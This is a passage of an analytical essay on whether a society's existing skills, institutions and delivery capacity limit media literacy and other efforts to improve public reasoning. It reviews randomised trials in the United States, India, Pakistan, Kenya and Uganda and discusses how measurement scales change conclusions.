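# How far a society's existing capacity limits efforts to improve public reasoning

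## What does it mean for a society's capacity to limit efforts to improve its reasoning?

Public reasoning is how a society's members and institutions form beliefs about shared questions, such as whether a vaccine is safe or whether a minister took a bribe, and use those beliefs to make decisions. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and belief, and an epistemic intervention is any deliberate effort to make people's or institutions' beliefs more accurate or their reasoning better. For example, schools teach pupils to judge sources, journalists publish fact-checks, governments ask randomly chosen citizens to study a question together, and AI developers offer assistants that check claims or explain evidence.

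One of the cheapest efforts to improve public reasoning is a list of tips on spotting false news, which Facebook promoted to its users in 14 countries in 2017. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave versions of the tips to people in the United States and India in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*. The American sample got better at telling real headlines from false ones, but a sample from a largely rural part of northern India showed no improvement.

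Of the several readings that fit the result, the most natural is that the tips draw on something people must already have, such as schooling, some experience of online news, or decent newspapers to compare a rumour with. If that is true in general, efforts to improve public reasoning do most for the societies that need them least, and elsewhere the money would do more good in ordinary schools. If it is wrong, funders who skip poorer countries are making a serious mistake. The answer also matters to people comparing this kind of work with other ways to make AI development go safely. Choosing among the readings requires some care about what "capacity" and "does most" mean.

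### Three layers of capacity

Baseline capacity is the capacity a society has before an intervention starts. It has three layers, all of which researchers measure badly: people's skills, the institutions that inform them, and the ability to deliver a programme and act on its results.

Skills include reading, background knowledge and media literacy, which means judging sources and claims in news, online content and talk. Years of schooling is the usual proxy for these skills because censuses and surveys already collect it, but it is unreliable. Badrinathan and Chauchard's *Researching and Countering Misinformation in the Global South* cites eight nationally representative surveys in Indonesia in which younger, wealthier and better educated respondents were *more* likely to believe falsehoods. Direct tests of skill avoid this problem, but nobody has settled which skill to test. *Using Psychological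 Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, separates media literacy from health literacy (finding and evaluating health content) and digital literacy (carrying out tasks online), but says the lines between them are increasingly blurred. According to *Hungarian, lazy, and biased*, some earlier studies linked competent use of the internet with less belief in fake news, while others found that only the ability to search for reliable information predicted accurate beliefs. Two researchers who test different skills could therefore easily rank the same pair of countries in opposite orders.

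Online survey panels in poorer countries mostly contain people who are educated, own a phone and know some politics, as Badrinathan and Chauchard point out. In South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, the panels also contain too few women. A researcher who relies on them will overestimate the skills of people in a poor country and so underestimate the gap between that country and a rich one.

The institutions that inform the public include schools, newspapers, broadcasters, universities and statistical offices. Common measures of them are expert ratings of press freedom and surveys of public trust. Trust surveys can mislead, because citizens may place great trust in a television channel that the ruling party controls. Badrinathan and Chauchard argue that in many weak states, elites have captured the traditional media and people fall back on relatives and neighbours, who sometimes spread falsehoods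 and sometimes correct them. Telling good sources from bad takes more work in these states. Professional fact-checkers often check a claim by looking at what other outlets report about it, which is of little use where the other outlets all have the same owner.

The remaining layer is delivery and response. Somebody has to train the teachers, print the materials, turn up each week and keep turning up. Delivery capacity is the part of baseline capacity that lies in the organisations that must run a programme, such as schools and ministries. Response is what courts, parliaments and agencies do once citizens believe something more accurate. Political scientists have a broader notion, state capacity, which Badrinathan and Chauchard define as a state's infrastructural and institutional power over its citizens, and they name the failure to get health information to people as one consequence of lacking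 it. A national score for state capacity says little about whether the schools of one district could run a weekly class. Better evidence comes from inside particular programmes: how many sessions took place, how many participants could afterwards recall what they had heard. Response is harder still to put a number on, because most trials end with a questionnaire and not with a public decision. (Where the ministry that would have to mend the schools is itself feeble, the weakness may sustain itself.)

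These layers can vary independently. A country can have well-schooled citizens and a captured press, or a free press that half the population cannot read. So "a society's capacity" refers to at least three quantities, and an intervention may depend on one while making up for a lack of another. For example, a lesson in judging sources might help less where few people read well, and more where people read well but the news misleads them.

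### Four ways capacity could matter

An intervention is a *complement* to capacity if it does more where capacity is already high. The classic argument for expecting this is the knowledge gap hypothesis. In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed that when the mass media bring more information into a society, people of higher status, measured by education, learn it faster, so the gap in knowledge widens. Less educated people also learn, but more slowly.

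They gave five reasons. Educated people read and understand better. They already know more, so they recognise a topic when it appears. They mix with more people who talk about public affairs. They more readily seek out, accept and retain such information. Finally, print, which then carried most science and political news, catered to their tastes and dropped a topic once it stopped being new, whereas advertisers repeat a message until everybody has got it.

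Tichenor and colleagues' most striking evidence came from opinion polls about space flight. In 1949 fewer than 20% of college-educated Americans believed that man would reach the Moon in the foreseeable future; by 1965 more than 80% did. Among those with only a grade-school education, the figure had risen to just 38%. However, the polls did not measure media coverage, and the college group of 1965 contained a larger share of young people than that of 1949, as the researchers acknowledge. In 1968 they ran something closer to a direct test. Interviewers asked 600 adults in Minneapolis and St Paul to read two science articles each and say what they remembered, and the scientists and other sources quoted in the articles judged whether the answers were accurate. Education correlated more strongly with understanding when the topic had often been on the front page. This held in all four comparisons,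 though for the articles people read first the differences were within the range of chance. For social science articles that people read second, for example, the correlation was 0.28 for much-publicised topics and 0.12 for the rest.

This is only suggestive, but later work has mostly supported it. Lind and Boomgaarden (2019), in *What we do and don't know*, pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found support for the central claim that more media information widens the gap. Television seemed to leave the gap unchanged, while print and especially online media appeared to increase it. The hypothesis does not support a conclusion about whole societies, because it compares groups who receive the same news in the same country. It also concerns how people take in information, not how they judge doubtful claims. A country with little schooling might gain as much as any other from a lesson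 written for its people.

An intervention is a *substitute* for capacity if it helps more where capacity is low, because it supplies what is missing. A person who already distrusts shocking headlines learns nothing from a tip to distrust them, and there may be many such people. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people asked to rate headlines already rate true news as much more accurate than false news. It concludes that most people do not lack the skill and that it may be more fruitful to work on their motivation. If so, teaching would mainly help those who do lack the skill, and there are presumably more of them where schools are poor.

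An intervention may not reach the people who need it most. Tichenor and colleagues describe an old campaign to inform the adults of Cincinnati about the United Nations. Its evaluators concluded that it had reached the people who needed it least and missed those it was meant for. An intervention can thus be a substitute for existing capacity among the people who receive it, yet still behave as a complement in the population because it mostly reaches people who need it less.

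A *threshold* is a level of capacity below which an intervention has little or no effect. Some requirements are close to all-or-nothing. A printed tip is useless to someone who cannot read, a fact-check sent by WhatsApp to someone without a phone, and a school course to a district without teachers. When capacity is an ordinary complement, slightly better schools make an intervention slightly more effective, but when there is a threshold, they add nothing until the society reaches it, and then they add a good deal. A threshold may also depend more on the form of the intervention than on the society, since reading the tips aloud quickly removes the barrier of illiteracy.

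Finally, the effect could *peak at middling capacity*, if the weakest cannot use the help and the strongest do not need it. Tichenor and colleagues found a hint of a peak with articles on medicine and biology, where earlier publicity made the most difference to understanding among people of middling education. They attributed this to those people's keen interest in health, which is a different mechanism, so the finding only weakly supports the general idea. But a peak would explain why researchers disagree. A researcher who compared a weak society with a middling one would correctly find that capacity and help are complements, while one who compared a middling society with a strong one would correctly find that they are substitutes.

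### What a trial measures

Most of the good evidence on these interventions comes from randomised trials, in which researchers decide by chance who gets the programme. With enough people, the two groups will be alike on average in age, schooling, politics and everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference between them is therefore due to the programme or to luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

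The most important outcome here is discernment, which is how much more a person believes true statements than false ones. Suppose people rate headlines from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate), and someone gives true headlines 2.9 on average and false ones 2.3. Her discernment is 0.6. If a lesson lowers both averages by 0.3, she believes false headlines less, but she also believes true ones less, and her discernment is still 0.6. This happened in *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, where the intervention made American adults doubt both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, studied an online game meant to train players to resist misinformation, and found no evidence that it improved their ability to tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

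Discernment, too, has a weakness when researchers use it across countries. People usually score higher on it if they believe established news outlets, but Badrinathan and Chauchard warn that in some countries no such outlets exist, or the existing ones are politically disputed. A respondent there who doubts everything may be reasoning quite well despite a low score.

Since different trials use different rating scales, researchers convert their results into standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores vary from person to person, and the effect in SD is

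effect = (average score with the programme − average score without it) ÷ SD of the scores.

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD means that the average person who got the programme does better than about 58% of those who did not. Many effects in this field are roughly that size. In the tips trial of Guess and colleagues, belief in false headlines fell by 0.20 SD in the United States and by 0.11 SD in a well-educated Indian sample recruited online. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports a 0.21 SD change in discernment after four weeks in an "informational autocracy", a regime that keeps power largely by controlling what people learn. So state control of the press may not rule out an effect of ordinary size. That result is uncertain, though, because it passed the conventional test of significance while a Bayesian analysis of the same data leaned towards no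 effect on overall discernment.

Dividing a gain by the SD makes trials comparable, but it also makes the result depend on how widely scores are spread. A gain of 6 marks on a test counts as 0.3 SD where scores have an SD of 20, but only 0.2 SD where they have an SD of 30. Scores will tend to be widely spread in a society where some people have degrees and others never went to school, so the same improvement will look smaller there.

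### The same gain on different scales

The standard deviation is not the only source of problems with scales. In an invented example, members of a low-capacity society, L, judge 40% of claims correctly, and members of a high-capacity society, H, judge 70% correctly. After the same programme runs in both, the figures are 52% and 80%.

| | Society L | Society H | Larger in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, before and after | 40% → 52% | 70% → 80% | |
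| Gain in percentage points | 12 | 10 | L |
| Growth in correct judgments | 30% | 14% | L |
| Share of errors removed | 20% | 33% | H |
| Factor by which the odds of a correct judgment rise | 1.63 | 1.71 | H |

L began with 60 errors in every hundred judgments and eliminated 12 of them, or a fifth. H began with 30 and eliminated 10, or a third. The odds of a correct judgment, which are the correct judgments divided by the wrong ones, rose from 40/60 to 52/48 in L and from 70/30 to 80/20 in H. Whether the programme counts as a substitute or a complement depends on the scale, which the data cannot settle. It is a substitute if measured by percentage points, since L gained more, and a complement if measured by the share of errors eliminated, since H eliminated a larger share.

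Statisticians have long known that which group gains more can depend on the scale used. *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* (2025) repeats an example from American guidance on drug trials in which one group of patients gains more in absolute terms, the other gains more in relative terms, and both gain equally on the odds scale. In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Loftus (1978) argued that percentages of correct responses are of interest only as evidence about some underlying quantity, and that researchers must say how the two are related before comparing groups. Rohrer and Arslan add that scales with a minimum and maximum are prone to this problem. H, for example, could have gained at most 30 points, however it was taught, while L could have gained 60.

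Some findings hold on every scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a review, calls a difference between groups removable if it disappears on some other scale, and notes that no scale can remove it when a treatment on average helps one group and harms the other. Rescaling also can't make the effects in two villages equal if the tips leave every judgment in one village unchanged and improve judgments in the other. A society below a real threshold, where the tips have no effect, would therefore look different from one above it on every scale. But when both societies gain something, the labels "complement" and "substitute" can switch with the scale.

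For those cases the right scale depends on the purpose. A health ministry that wants as many people as possible to judge a rumour correctly should count percentage points, and *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* cites an argument that this absolute scale is the most relevant one for public health. Someone who wants to predict what will happen in a third country might do better to use the scale on which the effect has been steadiest so far. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argues that an effect is more likely to carry over to new populations on such a scale. If the judgments feed into a vote, none of the rows in the table is quite the right measure, because the outcome can depend on whether a majority is correct. Suppose the share of citizens in L who get one important question right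 rises from 40% to 52%. L has gone from a mistaken majority to a correct one, which might change what the country does, while H had a correct majority all along.

The choice of scale also changes the impression that real results give, though less neatly than with the invented ones. Guess and colleagues found that the tips raised discernment on the four-point rating scale by 0.146 in the United States and by 0.063 in the online sample from India, so the American gain was more than twice as large. Relative to the discernment each group would have shown without the tips, the gains were 26.5% and 17.3%, which makes the American gain about one and a half times as large.

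### Why comparing two countries cannot isolate capacity

Randomisation makes the people within one trial comparable, but not the countries. Because respondents were not randomly assigned to live in America, the difference in capacity between the two countries is confounded with everything else that differs between them, even though the Americans who saw the tips were chosen at random.

The groups compared in the tips trial differed in many ways. The American version had 10 tips and the Indian version had 6. Americans took the survey online and saw each headline as Facebook would show it, with a photograph and the name of the source, while an interviewer read the headlines aloud in Hindi to the rural Indians. The headlines also covered different disputes, and the false ones may not have been equally easy to spot. To address these differences, the team also compared two groups within India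 that shared a language and a national election. But the online group consisted of volunteers from survey panels, of whom 76% were graduates and 90% used WhatsApp. The rural group was drawn at random from the electoral rolls of four constituencies in Uttar Pradesh, and only 6% were graduates and 11% used WhatsApp. Schooling, experience with online news, or having an interviewer read the headlines aloud may explain why the results differed.

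The tips may not have affected discernment differently in the two groups. One group showed an effect that chance could not easily explain and the other did not, but establishing a difference requires comparing the two effects directly. Guess and colleagues did this and found that the tips lowered belief in false headlines significantly less in the rural group. The effect on discernment was also smaller in that group, by 0.057 on the rating scale, but with a standard error (the margin of uncertainty) of 0.039, this difference could be due to chance.

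Half a century earlier, Tichenor and colleagues had the same problem comparing two neighbouring American towns, one of which had a newspaper strike in 1959. If newspapers widen knowledge gaps, the gap should have been narrower in the strike town, and it was. On an 11-question test of current affairs, college-educated people beat high-school-educated people by 0.44 questions there and by 1.08 in the other town. But although the towns were neighbours, the one without a strike was also smaller, less industrial and better off, and there was no test from before the strike. The researchers called their interpretation tentative.

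Comparing only two societies, however well matched, also cannot show the shape of the relationship between capacity and an effort's effect. The effect could be larger in the stronger society because capacity complements the effort, because a threshold lies between the two societies, or because the effect rises to a peak and then falls, with both societies on the rising side. Distinguishing these possibilities takes at least three levels of capacity, and in practice many more, because any single place has its oddities.

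A better design would run the same programme in several dozen districts and measure each district's literacy, media and schools beforehand. Within every district chance would decide who gets the programme, and chance would also decide the version, so that some people read the tips and others hear them, or some get a single session and others a term of them. The researchers could then see whether the effect rises with capacity, falls, jumps or humps, and whether a spoken version rescues it where few people read. Districts with bad schools also tend to have bad roads and little money, so the pattern would still not prove that schooling was the cause. For that, researchers would have to hand out some capacity at random too, which is less fanciful than it sounds. Badrinathan and Chauchard describe an experiment in Brazil that gave people a free six-month subscription to a national newspaper and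 found them better at identifying misinformation afterwards. Cross a gift of that kind with a set of tips, so that some people get both, some get one and some get neither, and the tips complement the newspaper if the two together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. (The sum on which scale, one has to add.)

Such trials have to be large. If researchers split a sample into a high-capacity half and a low-capacity half, the effect estimated in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the halves has four times the variance. So they need four times as many people to estimate the difference as precisely as the overall effect. If the difference is half as big as the overall effect, which would still seriously limit what the programme can do in poor places, they need sixteen times as many people to detect it equally well. For example, if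 a trial needs 5,000 people to detect the overall effect, it needs 80,000 to detect a difference half that size.

The places most worth studying have had the fewest trials. Countries that the United Nations classes as less developed have 84% of the world's people, but more than 80% of the experiments on countering misinformation took place in the Global North, according to a tally that Badrinathan and Chauchard cite.

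## Does media literacy teaching work where schooling is poor?

People who think media literacy teaching needs schooling to build on usually cite the tips trial, in which the rural Indians showed no gain. But a list of tips is about the least anyone could teach. Other researchers have tried longer or more personal lessons in poor places, up to a four-month course in Bihar, India's poorest state. If a lack of schooling limits what people can gain from such teaching, these lessons should also have achieved little.

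### Tips and an hour at home

In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, Guess and colleagues report that 66% of the Americans who received the tips could answer questions about them afterwards, compared with 28% of recipients in the online Indian sample. They then estimated the effect on these people alone, assuming that the tips did nothing for anyone else. Discernment rose by 0.223 on the four-point scale in the United States and by 0.221 in India. The estimates are rough, especially the Indian one, and the two quizzes may not have been equally hard. If they are right, the tips worked about equally well in both countries for people who absorbed them, and the average gain was larger in the United States because more people did. The gap in absorption could reflect the readers' schooling, or the tips may not have been clear enough for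 Indian readers.

Few people in the rural sample used WhatsApp, so they also lacked practice. The tips seemed to work about as well for those who did use it as for WhatsApp users in the online sample, but there were too few of them for a reliable estimate. Even where the tips worked, the benefit faded. After about three weeks, the American gain in discernment had shrunk to a third of its original size, and Guess and colleagues could no longer detect the Indian gain.

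Badrinathan (2020), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested a more substantial intervention in Bihar around the 2019 general election, with 1,224 participants. Interviewers spent an hour teaching a randomly chosen group in their own homes. They showed them how to use a fact-checking website and how to search for the origin of a picture, went through four false political stories, and left a flyer with tips. Two weeks later, the people they had taught were on average no better than the others at spotting false stories.

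The average result hides two opposite effects. Supporters of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India, became worse at recognising false stories that favoured their side, while other people improved. If an hour had been too little for people with so little schooling to learn anything, neither group would have changed. So at least some people seem to have understood the training, and party loyalty affected what they did with it. Badrinathan attributes this to motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards the conclusion they already prefer. She also allows that partisans may simply express support for their party when interviewed, in which case their beliefs may have changed less than their answers. In either case, the obstacle was party loyalty rather than a lack of skill, and more years of school might not have removed it.

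### Four months of classes

*Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when a larger team returned to Bihar with a full course. The state has 127 million people, a third of them below the poverty line, and 42% of its pupils drop out before tenth grade. About one in nine pupils in the trial owned a phone. Among those who did not take the course, 55% believed that exorcism cures snake bites.

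The trial covered 583 villages and 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18. The researchers randomly chose which villages would get the course, so all participating pupils in a village were in the same group. The course consisted of four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. In the first session, pupils learned what misinformation is and the harm it does. They then studied the biases of readers and news media, followed by how to judge sources, verify claims and decide what to share. The last session covered vaccines and how to respond when an older relative repeats a falsehood at dinner, which pupils practised by playing parent and child. The teachers used examples from health and avoided politics because a government agency was a partner in the project.

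Pupils in the other villages took four sessions of conversational English, so having a teacher, classmates and a reason to turn up should not explain a difference between the groups. The effects below are in standard deviations and compare pupils whose village got the media literacy course with pupils whose village got English, including those who skipped classes.

| Outcome | Soon after the course | About four months later |
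|---|---|---|
| Telling true health claims from false ones | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Telling true political claims from false ones | – | 0.31 |
| Judging which sources to trust | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Choosing which claims to share | 0.21 | – |
| Preferring scientific medicine | 0.21 | – |
| Awareness of misinformation and bias | no clear effect | – |
| Behaviour against misinformation | no clear effect | – |
| Parents telling true health claims from false ones | – | 0.27 |

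The gain of 0.32 SD is nearly three times the effect of the tips on belief in false headlines among Indians online. It was measured with eight statements about health, of which only two had come up in class, so pupils did not simply remember the answers. But the four true statements were easy, including the claims that smoking causes lung cancer and that washing hands prevents infections, which nearly everybody already believed. A pupil who had learned only to doubt anything odd would therefore have done well. Amar and colleagues found slightly more doubt about the true statements as well, which they consider acceptable in a place where people trust almost everything they hear.

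The results for political claims help to answer this worry. The claims spread during the 2024 election, after the course had ended, and no teacher had discussed them. Pupils who had taken the course believed the false claims 0.31 SD less than other pupils did, and believed the true ones about as much. Blanket doubt would have reduced belief in both. This is the best evidence that the course taught pupils a skill they could apply to a new subject, although it comes from a telephone survey of 2,059 pupils.

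The most surprising result is that the effect on parents is as large as the effect on the children, though the parents never went to a class and the typical mother had left school by fifth grade. The researchers suggest that families talked about the homework and read the handouts. That seems a large effect for handouts to produce, and I would want another trial to find it before relying on it.

The effect was also robust only for health claims, so parents may have learned particular facts from their children without getting better at judging claims in general.

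Pupils who had taken the course were, however, no better than the others at explaining ideas such as confirmation bias, which teachers had covered at least two months before the survey. To measure behaviour, the researchers entered pupils in a lottery and let them choose a subscription to either a serious newspaper or a popular entertainment magazine as the prize. They also invited pupils to become "truth ambassadors", who would help local government dispel rumours in a crisis. The course had no overall effect on these choices, though most pupils in both groups already gave the most public-spirited answers, which left little room for improvement.

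Girls learned to tell true from false as well as boys did, but Amar and colleagues report that only boys became more willing to act on what they had learned. For attitudes, such as saying that one would correct a friend, the gap between boys and girls was too large to put down to chance. The gap for the lottery and the ambassador role could be due to chance (p = 0.15). The researchers attribute the difference to girls in rural Bihar often lacking the freedom to contradict people in public. If they are right, people who learn to reason better may still not use those skills in public, for reasons unrelated to schooling.

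### Working around weak schools

The programme relied very little on Bihar's ordinary schools. When surveyors visited the state's public schools in 2022, only half of the enrolled children were present, and officials told the research team that teachers were overworked and often absent. So the team hired its own teachers. DataLEADS, a media literacy organisation in Delhi, picked 50 people from 400 applicants, among them schoolteachers, journalists and professional fact-checkers. It trained them for two days and gave them lesson plans that set out how to use the class time. Classes took place after school in 100 community libraries, most of them fairly new, with seats and blackboards.

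Jeevika, a state government agency that works on rural livelihoods, provided the libraries. It presented the course as official and promised a certificate to those who finished. Its local staff, all women, reminded families of upcoming classes, which may be one reason girls attended more than boys. Monitors visited at random to check whether the teacher was there. Pupils attended three of the four sessions on average, and 53% attended all four.

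The course was also adapted to what Bihar lacked. Pupils did not need a phone or an internet connection in class. Teachers taught them to notice an emotional tone, to ignore whether the speaker belonged to their own community, and to ask someone with relevant knowledge, such as the local health worker. They did not tell pupils to trust particular newspapers or channels, because the credibility of Indian media has declined and most news in the villages comes from relatives and friends.

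The course still needed delivery capacity, but it relied on Jeevika, a stronger institution than the public schools. Jeevika had lists of households, buildings, and staff whom villagers knew. More than a quarter of the parents who said they would enrol a child again mentioned their trust in the agency. The same course would be harder to run in a state with equally poor schools and no such agency.

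Amar and colleagues estimate that the course costs $4.84 per pupil, or less than $1 if public school teachers gave the lessons and one-off expenses such as writing the curriculum were excluded. But the researchers deliberately avoided using public school teachers, and nobody has measured how well the course works when they teach it. Other educational programmes have stopped working after governments took them over.

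### Reasons for caution

The pupils were volunteers. Jeevika's staff asked families whether a child wanted to join a government course, and the researchers randomly assigned villages only after 20 to 25 households in each had said yes. The comparison is therefore fair, but the results cover willing pupils who had stayed in school until at least eighth grade. In Bihar, this group excludes many of the children with the least education.

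A more awkward problem is that the two groups had different kinds of teacher. DataLEADS recruited those who taught about misinformation, while a local consultant recruited those who taught English. If the DataLEADS teachers were livelier or better educated, some of the 0.32 SD difference may be due to them and not to the curriculum. That matters a great deal to a ministry that wants to add the curriculum to its own timetable, though little to a funder who would buy the whole package.

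All the outcomes, including the behavioural ones, come from surveys. The team wanted to check whether pupils got vaccinated but could not get the records. After six hours of being taught that misinformation is dangerous, pupils knew which answers the examiner wanted and may have given them. The delay of several weeks before the survey reduces this problem, and a wish to please is unlikely to help pupils sort unfamiliar political stories correctly, but it may well have affected what they said about traditional medicine.

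The effect may also look larger because it is measured in standard deviations (SD). The pupils were alike in many ways, nearly all from government schools in poor villages, and scores can vary less in such a group, which makes the same gain larger in SD. The effects of 0.32 SD in Bihar and 0.11 SD among Indians online therefore do not mean that the course was three times as effective as the tips.

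Amar and colleagues warn against assuming that the course would work in other places with weak states and poor schools. They suspect that it succeeded partly because engaging classes were rare there. They also see no reason why it should fail in rich countries with good schools. These two opinions are in tension, because if novelty was part of the attraction, pupils who have engaging classes every day might gain less from four more. The course would then be a substitute for good schooling rather than a complement to it. Only a trial of the same course in a richer place could settle the question.

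Differences among the pupils offer weaker evidence. If the course required prior knowledge, pupils who knew more science at the start should have gained more, but they did not consistently do so. Family wealth, caste, religion and internet access also made no consistent difference. But even the best-off pupils in the sample were not very well off, so the study would have missed a dependence on capacity that appears only over a wider range. Party loyalty made no difference either, unlike in the earlier trial in Bihar, but this study measured it crudely. The researchers could not ask families about politics, so they asked prominent villagers how each caste tended to vote.

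### Had every earlier trial failed?

Amar and colleagues' course was not the first media literacy intervention in the Global South to have an effect, although they write that all earlier ones had produced null results. Their own article cites effects of 0.11 SD in India and 0.12 to 0.15 SD in Côte d'Ivoire. The Indian figure comes from the online version of the tips trial, in which discernment rose.

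The experiment in Côte d'Ivoire is weaker evidence for media literacy teaching than it seems. Its gains of 0.12 to 0.15 SD may have come from the treatments that dealt with people's motives. *Reducing Misinformation in a Polarized Context* (Gottlieb, Adida and Moussa, 2022) argues that literacy training overlooks people's wish to believe what suits their own group. Only one of the four treatments was training in digital literacy, according to *Mitigating online misleading information and polarization*, a page by the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that took part in the experiment. This training was a four-minute video in which a French journalist gave tips. A later review by Democratic Erosion, a consortium of researchers, reports that it had no effect on discernment or on what people intended to share.

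That review, Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), covers nine interventions in poorer countries, all tested in randomised trials. Four had positive effects, two had none, and three had mixed results. So the claim of universal failure is wrong, but all four successes were among people at university or online: the online Indians, undergraduates at a Nigerian university, English-speaking Facebook users in Kenya, and people in Kenya and Nigeria who had answered advertisements on Facebook. The narrower claim that nobody had yet shown a clear success among poorly schooled people offline would have been close to the truth.

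Democratic Erosion concluded that media literacy teaching seems to work better for people with more education and digital skill, and suggested that funders might give priority to them. One trial in the review found a similar pattern between countries. People online in 16 countries received the same four tips, which improved discernment in some rich countries but not in the poorer ones.

The closest thing to an exception came from Lahore, where Ali and Qazi (2021), in *Countering Misinformation on Social Media Through Educational Interventions*, recruited 750 social media users on foot in low- and middle-income areas. A third of them watched a three-minute video in Urdu with advice much like Facebook's tips. Another third watched the video, and an interviewer then went over the mistakes they had made when judging three false stories earlier, pointing out what should have given each story away.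 The remaining third got neither the video nor the feedback.

The video alone had no significant effect. The video with personal feedback improved people's recognition of false news by 0.14 SD, but did not improve their recognition of true news. The gain over all stories was only 0.076 SD, which was not significant at the usual threshold. The benefit went mostly to people with high digital literacy, whose gain on false news was almost twice the average. For those with low digital literacy, the gain was 0.07 SD and could have been due to chance.

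In Lahore, the teaching helped men tell true stories from false ones, but on the whole it made women more suspicious of both. The women had as many years of schooling as the men, and more of them could read English on social media, but fewer could connect a phone to the internet or search for something online. The skill that mattered may therefore have been one that people get from using a phone freely, which years of schooling would not measure well.

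A trial in Sierra Leone seems to conflict with the view that short lessons fail in poor countries. *Mercury Project Findings*, a summary by the Social Science Research Council, the American body that supported the work, describes two video trainings there. One gave people facts about vaccines and the other taught them to recognise misleading health content in general. The videos raised discernment by 12%, compared with 35% for the course in Bihar, and willingness to share true rather than false headlines by 32%, compared with 27% in Bihar. These percentages depend heavily on how well people did without the training, so they can't be used to rank the programmes. The summary doesn't give separate figures for the two videos, so it is unclear whether facts or skills helped more. The trainings seem to have reached people online, and if so, the trial is more like the successes in Kenya and Nigeria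 than the course in Bihar.

### Dose, fit or capacity

This pattern has three possible explanations. The programs that failed may have given people too little teaching (dose) or taught them in a form that did not suit them (fit), or the people may have lacked the skills to benefit from any teaching (capacity).

The Bihar course is strong evidence against the last of these in its simplest form, that media literacy teaching works only above some threshold of schooling. Rural Bihar is a likely place to find people below such a threshold, yet the pupils there made a large and fairly lasting gain. They may have been among the better educated of their generation, but they were not well educated by the standards of the online samples. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* also cites a review which found that school lessons on appraising health claims generally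 bring short-term gains, and an earlier large trial in Ugandan primary schools successfully taught a similar skill.

Capacity explains who benefits from brief, general advice. Tips and short videos worked mainly for people who were already online and often well educated. When people in Lahore got the same lesson, those with better digital skills gained the most. But everyone may still be able to learn if someone supplies the background needed to use the tips.

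Media literacy teaching clearly has to fit its audience, since a lesson on browsing fact-checking sites is no use to a pupil without a phone. The Lahore trial seems to give the most direct evidence that fit helps, because it assigned personal feedback at random. But feedback also meant more time with a teacher, so any benefit could have come from the extra teaching. With about 250 people in each group, the difference between the video with feedback and the video alone is also uncertain. Fit is probably not enough on its own. Badrinathan's hour of face-to-face training was built around Indian political rumours and how they spread on WhatsApp, which suited its audience much better than a list of tips, but on average it still failed.

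The most informative comparison is between that hour of teaching and the later six-hour course, because both took place in Bihar. It suggests that more teaching works better, but the two programmes differed in much more than length. The hour was taught to people at home, about political rumours, during an election. The course taught adolescents about health in a group, and the follow-up on politics tested pupils whose party loyalties may not yet have been fixed. Attendance provides another hint that the amount of teaching matters. Amar and colleagues found no effects among pupils who attended fewer than two sessions, and for most outcomes they found effects only among those who attended at least three. They rightly call this analysis biased, because keener pupils come more often.

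Democratic Erosion concluded that intensive programmes had done no better than light ones, which counts against the idea that more teaching works better. Five daily text messages improved the discernment of Kenyan Facebook users for at least seven weeks. But the review appeared before the Bihar results, and its intensive category contained just two programmes, Badrinathan's one-hour session and an eight-week course for Nigerian students. None of its trials tested a long course on people with little schooling, so it could not show what effect one would have.

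The most likely explanation for these findings is that how much teaching people need depends on the skills they already have. People who have been to good schools and spend their days online can make use of a few tips, because they already have most of the skill. People without that background can learn it too, but they need hours of teaching in a form that suits them. If so, poor schooling makes success harder but not impossible. The teaching is cheap, at about $5 a pupil, but hard to organise, since somebody has to find good teachers and get pupils to come back.

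A further trial in Bihar could test this fairly cheaply. It would give villages one, two or four sessions and randomly assign either a hired teacher or the local schoolteacher to each class. If one session with a good teacher worked nearly as well as four, there would be little reason to think that more sessions help. If four sessions with the local schoolteacher had no effect, the limit would be the teaching rather than the pupils' own schooling.

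## Within one society, do people with better skills gain more?

Ordinary schoolteachers in central Uganda have already taught a course much like Bihar's. It came from Informed Health Choices, a project in which researchers from East Africa and Norway write lessons on judging claims about medical treatments. Its trials can show whether skilled people learn more from such lessons, and more reliably than a comparison of two countries can, because children in one trial live under the same government, hear much the same news and take the same test. If good readers gain more than poor ones, those factors can't be the reason.

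### Nine lessons in primary school

Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention on the ability*, randomly assigned 120 primary schools to teach the course or carry on as usual. In the 60 schools that taught it, teachers attended a two-day workshop and then gave nine 80-minute lessons in one term to children aged 10 to 12, with about 84 children per teacher. The lessons used a textbook with a comic story and covered 12 ideas, for example that one person's recovery is weak evidence that a treatment works.

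At the end of term, 10,183 children answered 24 multiple-choice questions. Those who had taken the course got 62.4% right on average, and the others got 43.1%. Of those who had taken the course, 69% reached the pass mark of 13 correct answers, compared with 27% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the schools, the researchers estimated that the course raised the average score by 20 percentage points and the pass rate by 50. The course reduced wrong answers by about a third, from 57% to 38%.

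A child who guessed every answer would have got about 39% right, so the children who didn't take the course knew hardly anything of what the test measured, yet the course still worked.

The effect in Uganda is more than one standard deviation, several times the 0.32 SD in Bihar, but the two tests differ too much for a fair comparison. The project's own researchers developed the Ugandan test, and it covered exactly the ideas in the lessons, which the other children had never studied. Ssenyonga, Oxman and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the informed health choices educational intervention*, warn that tests of this kind produce larger effects than tests of material that both groups have studied.

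### What better readers gained

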